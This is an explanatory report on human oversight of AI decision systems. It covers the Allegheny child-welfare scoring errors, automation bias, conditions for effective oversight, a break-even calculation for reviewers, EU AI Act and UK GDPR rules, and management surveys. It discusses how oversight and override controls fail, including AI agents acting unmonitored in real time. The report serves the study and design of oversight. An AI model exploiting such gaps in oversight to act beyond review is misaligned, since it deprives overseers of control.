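# Do staff understand AI's limits well enough to override it?

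## What overriding an AI system requires of a member of staff

In many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI), a member of staff can override the system by rejecting or changing its output before it takes effect. That output might be a score for a case, a draft letter or a recommended decision. Overriding is part of human oversight, in which people monitor an AI system in use and can intervene to reduce its risks. Oversight depends on staff knowing something about the system's limitations, meaning the kinds of case it tends to get wrong and the signs that it has done so. In a survey that PwC UK published in August 2026, 92% of IT leaders were highly confident in their ability to override AI outputs, but only 23% were completely confident that their workforce understood AI's limitations.

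### A wrong risk score and the steps to an override

Hotline workers at the child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate an allegation of abuse or neglect, which they call screening it in. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses a large amount of administrative data to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. Some high-scoring calls are also labeled "mandatory screen-in", and workers need a supervisor's approval to drop them. The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros by mistake, so some of the scores workers saw were too low or too high, though mostly not by much.

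De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers screened in 66% of all calls with a mandatory label and 57% of those that had the label only because of a miscalculation, so they let more than half of the mistaken labels stand. The difference was larger in the middle of the scale. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigators later opened services for more than half of the underestimated families whom workers had screened in, compared with 15% of the others in that band, so the workers seem to have been picking up real risk, apparently without knowing that the fault existed.

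In one such override, a caller describes a household that sounds dangerous, but the screen shows a low score. The worker has to notice the mismatch and doubt the score rather than her own impression of the call. She then has to check the family's history in the county's records and decide whether the discrepancy matters, since a score that is off by one point may change nothing. Finally, she has to act, which means persuading a supervisor if the error is an unwarranted mandatory label. If she fails at any of these steps, the wrong output takes effect.

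*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a similar loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. For monitoring to work, cues that something is wrong have to be available, and the person has to detect them and interpret them correctly. A reviewer who sees only the score has nothing to compare it with. In Allegheny, cues were available because workers could still hear the allegation and open the underlying records, where the correct child welfare history remained. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this was a key reason the workers caught the errors they did.

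### Automation bias, over-reliance and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. It does harm early, before anyone has doubted the system. It produces errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system did not flag a problem, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. A hotline worker makes an omission error by dismissing a call about a real danger because its score is low, and a commission error by sending investigators to a family because of an inflated score.

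Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that automation bias is especially likely when a system works reliably, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. Laziness is therefore not the only explanation. If nothing bad happens for a while, this inattention becomes a habit, which psychologists call "learned carelessness".

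Over-reliance means following AI output that is wrong. Automation bias is one cause, but a person who checks the output conscientiously will also over-rely on it if they lack the knowledge to see the error. Some people instead ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing it make mistakes, which researchers call algorithm aversion, and they lose the benefit of its correct outputs.

Employers want appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Researchers have not yet settled on terms for describing it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, sorts decisions by whether the person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision were correct. When a person starts out wrong and then takes correct advice, one scheme in the review labels the result "correct AI reliance"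 and another labels it "beneficial over-reliance". A single overall figure can also mislead, because someone who accepts every output of a system that is right 95% of the time relies on it appropriately in 95% of cases without ever catching an error.

### Three levels of understanding

When a manager says that staff understand AI's limitations, the claim could refer to at least three things:

- knowing that AI errs, which is general knowledge and needs no acquaintance with any particular product;
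- knowing where this system errs, for instance which inputs it lacks and which cases it handles badly;
- recognising an error in the case at hand.

Only recognising that an output is wrong leads directly to an override, and this ability does not always accompany other kinds of understanding. The Allegheny workers recognised some miscalculated scores without being told about the faulty queries, because they had another way to reach the answer. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped users understand how the algorithm worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), says more generally that AI explanations tend to clarify routine decisions but may leave users no better at spotting the exceptional case that the system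 is ill-equipped to handle.

Reviewers do not have time to check everything, so knowing where a system errs is still very useful for choosing which outputs to check. Four types of failure are common enough that staff need to know them.

Only systems that generate text or images fabricate content. They can produce a made-up reference, quotation or figure in the same style as a genuine one. Rereading the output does not reveal the fabrication, so the reviewer has to look for the source.

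Systems also do badly on cases unlike their training data. EDPS gives the example of a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. In an example closer to office work, IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsuitable treatments, particularly for rare cancers and atypical patients. Its providers had assumed that oncologists would catch such errors, but according to EDPS, many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it confidently.

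Sometimes the system lacks context that the person has. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection with a tool similar to Allegheny's, gives an example. The written details of a referral never reach the state's servers, so the developers could not build them into the algorithm, but workers hear the full allegation read aloud before anyone looks up the score. This is probably the easiest limitation to teach, since staff can learn once what goes into the score.

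Misleading confidence makes all the others harder to catch. EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot reliably assess their own limits, and that even a system that registers high uncertainty may have no way to hand the case to a person. An output can therefore be badly wrong even when it has a high confidence score or is fluently and confidently worded. Staff who check only when the system warns them will miss these errors.

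### Why understanding is not enough

Suppose that the worker has recognised the error. She can still fail to override it, for reasons that have nothing to do with what she knows. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions that a person must meet for oversight to be effective, by which they mean that it actually mitigates risk:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option".
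- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would lead to.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on a course of action and follow through. Extreme tiredness rules this out, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to mitigate the risk, with due regard for everyone whom the decision affects.

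On this account, each condition is necessary and together they are sufficient, though each comes in degrees and a hospital may need them met to a higher degree than a warehouse. Understanding AI's limitations is only part of one condition, epistemic access.

Two public programmes that EDPS describes show how the other conditions fail. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much support each person got. Client advisers had formal authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use that authority. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides. Better knowledge of the algorithm would not have restored the causal power those managers had taken away. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme of 2016 to 2019 compared tax data with the incomes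 that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices where the figures differed. EDPS accepts that staff had, at least in theory, both the power and the understanding to override it. But management set targets for volume, and many employees processed the notices without proper review. Staff lacked fitting intentions, and the organisation had shaped the intentions they did have.

Small procedural choices also affect whether staff override a system. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to justify decisions may make people more attentive, but that someone who must file a report after every override may keep quiet when unsure of having a good explanation. Allegheny creates a similar obstacle by requiring a supervisor's approval. Workers there still dropped about a third of the calls with a mandatory label, so such obstacles don't always prevent overrides, though these data don't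 show how many this one prevented.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for an outcome when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On that view, an organisation that names a reviewer who has no realistic way of knowing when the system is wrong has assigned blame to someone who is not morally responsible. Gaube and colleagues similarly worry that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control.

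### Bainbridge and the loss of skill

Automation also makes overriding harder, because people who rarely do a task are poor at taking it over when something goes wrong. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*. She was writing mainly about industrial process plants, where automatic control handles normal running and a human operator deals with faults.

"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly expert operator who has only been monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people seldom use it. Because this knowledge develops only through use and feedback, people retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter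 to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to act quickly in an emergency doesn't have that time. The takeover also comes when the process is already behaving oddly, so it requires more skill than ordinary work.

Bainbridge thought monitoring an automatic system was harder than it looks. Research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The task is also flawed in principle, since the organisation installed the system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its work. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task", because if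 human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear on what basis a human could decide which of the computer's decisions to accept.

Not all of this applies to office work. A caseworker who reads every file does a quite different job from an operator watching a dial that rarely moves, and a person may be able to spot an absurd decision without being better than the system on average. The point about skill applies fairly well. The Allegheny call workers had learned to make screening decisions before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether recruits who had always worked with a score would do as well. Bainbridge raised the same concern about process plants, where former manual operators relied on skills that later generations could not be expected to have.

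She suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, if that was impossible, practise on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She advised against making the computer fail more often on purpose to keep operators attentive, because they would then stop trusting it. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

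### The arithmetic of overriding

A simple calculation using two rates for the reviewer leads to a similar conclusion. The detection rate, d, is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the false override rate, f, is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, explain why both are needed, using signal detection theory, a psychological framework for how people tell a signal from noise. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily that person reports an error given the same evidence. If a manager simply tells reviewers to be more suspicious, they will probably override more of everything, and f will rise along with d. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the same concern, that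 measures against automation bias can lead people to discount good outputs too heavily.

Now let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. Assume that a reviewer who catches an error corrects it, and that a false override turns a correct output into an error. Per case, review then removes e × d errors and adds (1 − e) × f, so it helps only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

or, equivalently, if d / f is greater than (1 − e) / e. The table works this through for 1,000 cases and a hypothetical reviewer with d = 40% and f = 2%.

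| AI error rate (e) | Errors without review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review | d / f needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 | 9 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 | 19 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | about 20 | about 26 | 99 |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. When the system's error rate is 10%, review removes over a fifth of the errors. At 5% it is barely worth doing, and at 1% it more than doubles the number of errors, because wrong outputs are so rare that the reviewer spoils more correct outputs than they fix wrong ones. A more accurate system therefore needs a more discriminating reviewer. To break even at 1% with the same detection rate, the reviewer could wrongly override only about four correct outputs in every thousand.

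A detection rate of 40% is plausible. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants overrode wrong AI advice in 40.0% of cases when it came without explanations and 37.7% when it came with them, a difference well within chance. The 2% is an assumption, and possibly a generous one. Neither rate can be taken from Allegheny, because the formula needs cases with a known right answer. Workers there overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels and 34% of all mandatory labels, but the score was only one factor in the decision, and a worker who dropped a call with a correctly calculated label may have been right to do so.

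It also assumes, too generously, that the reviewer corrects every error they catch. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) has a more realistic model, in which a person who rejects the advice falls back on their own judgement. Suppose that this judgement is right with probability p, and that the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's. The condition for review to help then keeps the same form, but d becomes p multiplied by the chance of rejecting wrong advice, and f becomes (1 − p) multiplied by the chance of rejecting correct advice. The share of the AI's errors that a reviewer corrects can therefore never exceed p. Someone who would get 60% of the cases right unaided can correct at most 60% of the AI's errors, however suspicious they are, and fewer if they and the system find the same cases hard. The loss of skill that Bainbridge described lowers p, so reviewers correct fewer errors and spoil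 more good outputs.

The calculation so far treats all errors as equally harmful, but they seldom are. If an AI error that slips through does c times as much harm as a false override, review is worthwhile when c × e × d exceeds (1 − e) × f. For the reviewer in the table and a system that is wrong 1% of the time, c has to be more than about 5. A child protection agency might well decide that leaving a child in danger is more than five times as harmful as making an unnecessary visit. It would then be right to keep the reviewer, even though the total number of errors would rise.

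## What EU and UK law asks of the people who oversee AI

The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use certain AI systems to assign a competent person to oversee them. UK data protection law has no such general duty. An organisation in the UK that offers safeguards may leave most decisions entirely to a machine, but it can say that a person took a decision only if that person was meaningfully involved. Lawmakers in both places have recently loosened their rules, and the EU's main oversight duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

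### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, the organisations that use them in their work. Its oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as sorting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness (listed in Annex III). Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device (Annex I). A chatbot that helps staff draft letters would not normally be high-risk.

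Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a law firm's copy of the Act with this year's amendments marked. Article 14, which the amendments leave as it was, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
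- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

To monitor a system for anomalies, an overseer has to know more than that AI makes mistakes. They have to know where that system errs and recognise an error in the case at hand. But Article 14 only requires the provider to make this possible, and it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The item on automation bias is weaker still, since a person can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* questions whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead of only requiring awareness of it.

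Overseers depend on the provider for much of what they know about a system's weak points. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires instructions for use that cover the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, criticise the Act for using "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, which they think creates legal risk for developers. This loose usage also makes it harder to say what providers should show overseers.

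Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This matches part of the account by Sterz and colleagues, in which competence and training contribute to epistemic access, and authority contributes to causal power. The managers in Poland's employment services who forbade overrides would have struggled to comply with such a rule. But the Act does not say how much competence is "necessary". It prescribes no syllabus, number of hours or test, so a deployer could argue that a short course was enough, and a regulator who disagreed would have no figure to cite.

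Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

### The weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4 covers the rest of the workforce. It applies to providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, and concerns AI literacy, or general knowledge of how AI systems work, what they can do and how they fail. It has applied since February 2025, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed its wording when it came into force on 27 July 2026.

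The original Article 4 of the *EU AI Act* required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The amended article requires them to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and adds that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

The old duty was already weak, because an employer only had to do its best. But it was aimed at a result, so someone could at least ask whether a company's staff knew enough. An employer can now probably comply by running a suitable course, even if it never checks whether anyone learned anything. It must still take account of its staff's knowledge and experience, the context in which they use the system and the people the system affects, so showing every employee the same video might not be enough.

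In the recitals, where they give their reasons, EU lawmakers say that a stringent duty did not suit every type of organisation and added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. They refer to data on this burden but give no figures. They also call AI literacy a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions", in effect hoping that employers will train their staff anyway. The Commission has to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of member states' representatives, has to recommend common objectives.

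The sentence about not guaranteeing a level of AI literacy applies only to Article 4. Article 26(2) still requires the overseer of a high-risk system to have the necessary competence. A bank could satisfy Article 4 by offering all its staff a course, and still breach Article 26(2) if the person reviewing its credit scores did not understand the course.

### When the high-risk duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates now depend on the kind of system and on when it first went on the market or into use.

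| High-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| New system that is high-risk under product law (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| System already on the market or in use at the relevant date | Only if its design then changes significantly |
| Older system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even if its design has not changed |

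The exemption for older systems applies to a type and model, not just to the individual copies already sold. If a company first sells a CV-sorting tool in November 2027, it could sell the same tool to new employers in 2029, and neither the company nor those employers would have to meet the high-risk duties as long as the design stayed the same. Vendors update AI products often, so many products will probably lose the exemption, but that depends on which updates count as significant.

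For regulated products, the Commission may also limit Article 14 and certain other articles where product law already protects people at least as well. Machinery leaves the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write the relevant high-risk requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. Those requirements include human oversight by design, but the list of provisions to carry over does not include Article 26.

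A second change may help organisations that adapt someone else's system. If a company turns a general-purpose tool into a high-risk one, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then tell it about "known limitations and failure modes", unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use. Without this information, the company would have to find the weak points itself before it could explain them to an overseer.

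Of the three articles, only Article 4 applies for now. An EU employer that uses AI to sort job applicants in late 2026 has to support its staff's general AI literacy, but the AI Act does not yet require it to appoint a reviewer who understands the sorting tool.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK's rules are in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, its main data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced them to replace the old Article 22, which had prohibited most important decisions made solely by machine. According to Wiggin's *Automated decision making*, the rules apply when a system makes a significant, solely automated decision about a person. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect, such as the refusal of a loan.

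Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

**Article 22B** restricts solely automated decisions that use special category data, such as data on health or ethnicity. Organisations can make them only in limited circumstances, for example with the person's explicit consent.

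Article 22C sets out four safeguards for the solely automated decisions that the law allows. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

**Article 22D** allows the government to make regulations on, among other things, which cases do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement.

Much therefore depends on what "meaningful" means, which the statute leaves mostly to interpretation. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is updating its guidance on the point and consulted on a draft from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO 2026). It had not published a final version by late June and does not appear to have done so since, so the wording may still change.

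According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the draft guidance requires human involvement to be active and not tokenistic. Reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and occasional spot checks do not count as human involvement in every decision. The involvement must also come at the right time. In a report on recruitment, ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says that helping to design a hiring tool does not count as involvement in its recommendations, because the design work happens long before the tool scores any candidate.

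A decision's legal status can therefore depend on how well its reviewer understands the system. For example, an employer might use software to rank job applicants and have a recruiter sign off every rejection. If the recruiter doesn't know what the ranking leaves out and never departs from it, the employer would struggle to show meaningful human involvement. The rejections would then count as solely automated, and the employer would owe applicants the four safeguards. If the software also used health data, the rejections might be unlawful altogether. When an applicant asks for human intervention, that reviewer must also understand the system, because otherwise the new review will repeat the original decision.

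The draft requires more knowledge than the EU's Article 4, and about as much as Article 26(2). Of the four things a reviewer must understand, the AI's limitations matter most for overriding it. The research on Facebook's News Feed suggests that knowing the AI's logic may help less than one would expect. The draft's test also concerns reviewers' preparation, so an organisation could meet it with well-trained reviewers who still miss most errors.

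The UK test, too, requires more than training. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit, says that reviewers need appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge decisions, and names automation bias as a cause of reviews that are not meaningful. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, and the regulator has found the same among recruiters.

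### Green's objection

All these rules are based on the assumption that a suitable person, properly trained and equipped, can oversee an algorithm. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that this is mostly untrue. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require human input to be "meaningful".

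Green's argument has two steps. The first is that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies require of them. An organisation can satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by adding an official who approves whatever the algorithm recommends. Rules that demand more "meaningful" oversight tend not to define the word, and Green doubts that the usual remedies, including training, are enough to make people good at catching an algorithm's mistakes.

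Second, when a government adopts such a policy anyway, having a human overseer makes a flawed or controversial algorithm look acceptable without fixing its underlying problems. Agencies and vendors can then blame the overseer when the algorithm causes harm. If Green is right, oversight that doesn't work is worse than none, because without it the agency might have had to improve the algorithm or stop using it.

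Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, and that people may not be good at evaluating the decisions (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). More training would, at best, help only with the second problem.

The first step is too strong if it means that people can never oversee algorithms. The call workers in Allegheny County caught some miscalculated scores, though they missed too many to be the main protection. The dispute is about how often people catch errors and under what conditions, and neither the AI Act nor the UK draft settles that by requiring competence.

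### Replies to Green

One reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. Teodorescu and colleagues note that it can promote human dignity, legitimacy and accountability, and that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a human takes part in the decision. A rejected applicant may well want a person to have considered her case, even if that person would have reached the same decision. But anyone who makes this reply partly concedes Green's second step. If people trust a system because of a reviewer who cannot correct it, their trust is misplaced, and the reviewer's presence has made accountability worse. Teodorescu and colleagues accept that human oversight does not solve every problem and that the case for it assumes people can do the job.

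Another reply to the claim that people *cannot* oversee algorithms is that oversight has often failed because organisations set it up badly, as Poland's employment services did. Article 26(2) explicitly covers training and authority, and its reference to "necessary support" could cover time. This reply is fair, but it depends on regulators enforcing conditions that are expensive for employers. An organisation that installed AI to save staff time has little reason to give reviewers the time they need.

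Green proposes instead that institutions prove oversight works before they rely on it. In the first of two stages, a government agency must justify using the algorithm at all and show that empirical evidence supports its planned form of human oversight. In the second, the public must have a chance to review this justification democratically, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only if the justification is approved.

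This puts the burden of proof on the agency. To show that its reviewers catch enough errors, the agency would need the algorithm's error rate and the reviewers' detection and false override rates. If these fell short of break-even, it could improve the algorithm, redesign the review or abandon the project. One weakness of the proposal is that evidence gathered before adoption can go out of date, since reviewers may lose skill and the system's error rate may change. The proposal is also meant for governments. A private employer has no equivalent of democratic approval, but it could still produce the evidence required at the first stage.

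EU law already has something similar to that first stage. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, public bodies and some private deployers must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how they will implement human oversight, but it does not have to include evidence that the overseers can detect the system's errors.

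## What managers say in surveys

Few employers publish figures on how many AI errors their reviewers catch, so much of the evidence on oversight inside companies comes from surveys of managers. Managers know which controls their organisation has and whom it holds responsible, but they seldom watch employees review wrong outputs. Many of these surveys come from companies that sell AI systems or advice on managing them, and that benefit when the results make their services look necessary.

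### The PwC and CIO.com survey

The contrast between 92% and 23% comes from PwC's *Human oversight* (2026), which presents research that the trade publication CIO.com conducted with PwC UK. The research asked where, when and how people should take part in decisions that AI supports. Its main results were:

- 93% of decision-makers called oversight of AI important or critical, but only 7% had it consistently embedded across their organisation.
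- 92% of IT leaders expressed high levels of confidence in their ability to override AI outputs.
- 23% were completely confident in their workforce's understanding of AI's limitations.
- In 63% of organisations, accountability for AI-supported decisions sat with the technology function.

When asked where human judgement was most concentrated, between 45% and 48% of respondents named each of validating outputs, investigating anomalies, and monitoring risk or compliance. Validating outputs is the closest of these to overriding, and fewer than half named it, though the question may have limited how many answers they could pick. Just over half (53%) said human involvement improved accuracy more than anything else. This is their opinion, and although accuracy can be measured, PwC gives no sign that anyone had measured it.

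PwC's page does not give the number of respondents, the dates of the survey or the wording of the questions, and the firm does not appear to have published them elsewhere. A webinar PwC recorded with CIO on the same subject, *Drive successful AI through good governance, oversight and accountability*, does not describe the method either. The page refers variously to "IT leaders", "decision-makers" and "organisations", so the percentages may not all describe the same group.

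The missing sample size matters less than the missing wording. If only 100 people had answered, the margin of error on the 23% would be about eight percentage points either way, far too small to account for a difference of 69 points. That margin would not cover a biased selection of respondents, for instance if people with a strong interest in AI were more likely to take part. Without the wording, readers can't tell exactly what the leaders said they were confident about, and the meaning of the comparison depends on that.

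PwC also has a commercial interest in the result. It advises companies on AI governance, and two of its executives describe their client work in the webinar. The article calls each of the gaps it reports "solvable" and an opportunity for organisations that move quickly. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it gives PwC a reason to compare the results that are furthest apart.

### How much of the gap is real

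"High levels of confidence" and "completely confident" are different thresholds. The first probably combines the top two or more answers on a scale, while the second is presumably the top answer alone. The choice of threshold can greatly change the reported figure. In *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 13% of businesses already using AI said they were completely ready to use more of it, and another 41% said they were fairly ready. One could truthfully report either that 54% were ready or that 13% were completely ready.

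The published figures limit what a fair comparison would show. This assumes that the same leaders answered both of CIO.com's questions on the same scale, and that those with "high levels of confidence" include the completely confident.

| Threshold used for both questions | Confident in ability to override | Confident in workforce's understanding | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence or above | 92% | 23% to 100% | −8 to 69 points |
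| Complete confidence | 0% to 92% | 23% | −23 to 69 points |

So 69 points is the largest gap consistent with these answers. The like-for-like gap could be much smaller. It could even be reversed, although that seems unlikely.

The questions also concern different things. An IT leader's "ability to override" might mean that the software has a reject button, that the IT department can switch the system off, or that an employee would in practice reject a bad output. A head of IT would naturally think of the technical controls first. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the 92% may mostly be about causal power, while the 23% is about other people's epistemic access. A leader could rate one highly and the other poorly without contradiction. PwC draws much the same distinction between believing that a team can intervene and knowing that it will recognise when it should.

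Even the technical power to intervene may be weaker than PwC's 92% implies. *UK CIOs struggle to govern surge in business AI agents* (Salivio, 2026) reports a survey in which only 23% of chief information officers (CIOs) at large UK businesses could monitor all their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) in real time. Nobody can override an agent that acts immediately and unobserved. In the same survey, 92% said that agents were already part of business-critical work. The percentages match PwC's by coincidence, as this is a separate survey with different questions.

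Other surveys of senior technology staff had similar results. ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information* reports that two-thirds of the 2,000 technology executives IBM surveyed had to take responsibility for AI systems they could not realistically supervise. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, 87% of whom pointed to a gap in how AI is approved and controlled. PwC's respondents may have been thinking of simpler tools, such as a drafting assistant whose text goes out only when a person sends it. Or managers may sound confident when asked about their abilities and worried when asked about their problems. IBM sells software for governing AI, so it had as much reason to ask about problems as PwC did to contrast the two.

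### IT leaders as judges of other people's staff

A claims handler at an insurance company usually reports to the head of claims, not to the CIO. The CIO may know who has completed training and which tools people log in to, but has few chances to see how a claims handler interprets an AI recommendation. The 23% could therefore reflect how little CIOs know about the workforce as much as what they know of its weaknesses. A head of claims might be more confident after watching the team catch errors, or less confident after dealing with errors the team missed.

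The technology function reportedly answers for AI-supported decisions in 63% of organisations, which would mean that many of the people accountable for a decision neither make it nor manage those who do. PwC regards this separation as the point where oversight breaks down. CIO Dive reports that technology leaders are most often held accountable for AI's success, although they often cannot see all the tools and processes their company uses.

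Answers also vary with the respondent's job. ITPro's *Execs are happy to let AI make decisions for them* describes research by the software company TeamViewer, in which more than six in ten executives said they would trust AI to make decisions without human oversight. Only four in ten IT decision-makers said the same, and only three in ten IT decision-makers in the UK. PwC might well have published quite different numbers if it had put its questions to chief executives or heads of department.

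If the same leaders answered both questions, at most 23 of the 92 percentage points can belong to people who were completely confident in their workforce. At least 69% of leaders were therefore highly confident about overriding AI but had some doubt that their staff understood its limitations. This holds whatever the thresholds were, but it is weaker than the headline because the doubt could be slight, and a sensible manager should have some. Complete confidence that several thousand employees understand the limits of products that vendors keep changing would be hard to justify, so the 23% who claimed it may be more worrying than the other 77%.

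The contrast between 93% and 7% is better in one respect, since both figures concern oversight itself. But it's easy to call oversight important, and "consistently embedded across the organisation" is a demanding standard that a company would fail if one department in ten had no review process. BSI (2026), the British standards body, which also sells certification, includes a similarly low figure in a table of AI governance research, where 12% of organisations had human oversight policies for their AI systems. It is fairly safe to conclude that most organisations endorse human oversight but haven't made it routine.

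### Businesses that say they check AI outputs

The UK government's survey asked about behaviour, which is better than asking about confidence. IFF Research and Technopolis Group carried it out for DSIT, completing 3,500 telephone interviews between February and May 2025 with private businesses of at least five employees. Interviewers asked to speak to the person responsible for technology. The government commissioned the research to support its policy of encouraging businesses to adopt AI, though DSIT has nothing to sell.

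Of the 700 businesses that used AI, 67% reported significant human input or checking of its outputs, 17% reported some, 10% reported a little and 2% reported none. DSIT highlights the 84% that reported significant or some input or checking. The ICO repeats the 84% and the 67% in its draft impact assessment.

These answers describe effort, and the survey makes even that hard to judge. The answer options combine "input or checking", so a firm whose staff write careful instructions for a chatbot but barely read its output could reasonably choose "significant". Respondents also decide for themselves what "significant" means. The published table carries the wording of a different question by mistake, so readers cannot see exactly what the interviewers asked. DSIT acknowledges that its approach gives no insight into "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without the organisation's knowledge.

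Follow-up interviews with 100 of the businesses, some of which did not use AI, give more detail on what checking involves. Most of those that used AI said a person always reviewed the outputs, but the reviewer was usually whoever had used the tool. One small company said the person who generates a blog post with ChatGPT has to know the subject to proofread it. Only a few businesses had a specific procedure, typically a checklist. Some did no checking, usually because they rarely used AI or thought the task was too simple to need checking. One large business said its use of ChatGPT for time-saving tasks required no oversight.

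Under this informal arrangement, the reviewer knows the subject and is well placed to notice an error. But she is also the person who turned to AI to save time, and if she checks too little, nobody else will notice. The interviews also showed that businesses were often unclear about the technology behind the tools they used, although an employee may not need to know how a language model works to spot a wrong price in a draft quotation.

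DSIT's respondents were probably closer to the work than PwC's. Most UK businesses are small, and someone who looks after technology in a firm of eight people can see what colleagues do with ChatGPT. But most of the AI use reported was for generating text, and the survey left out public administration, health and education, so it covers few settings where staff review a score that affects someone's benefits or medical treatment.

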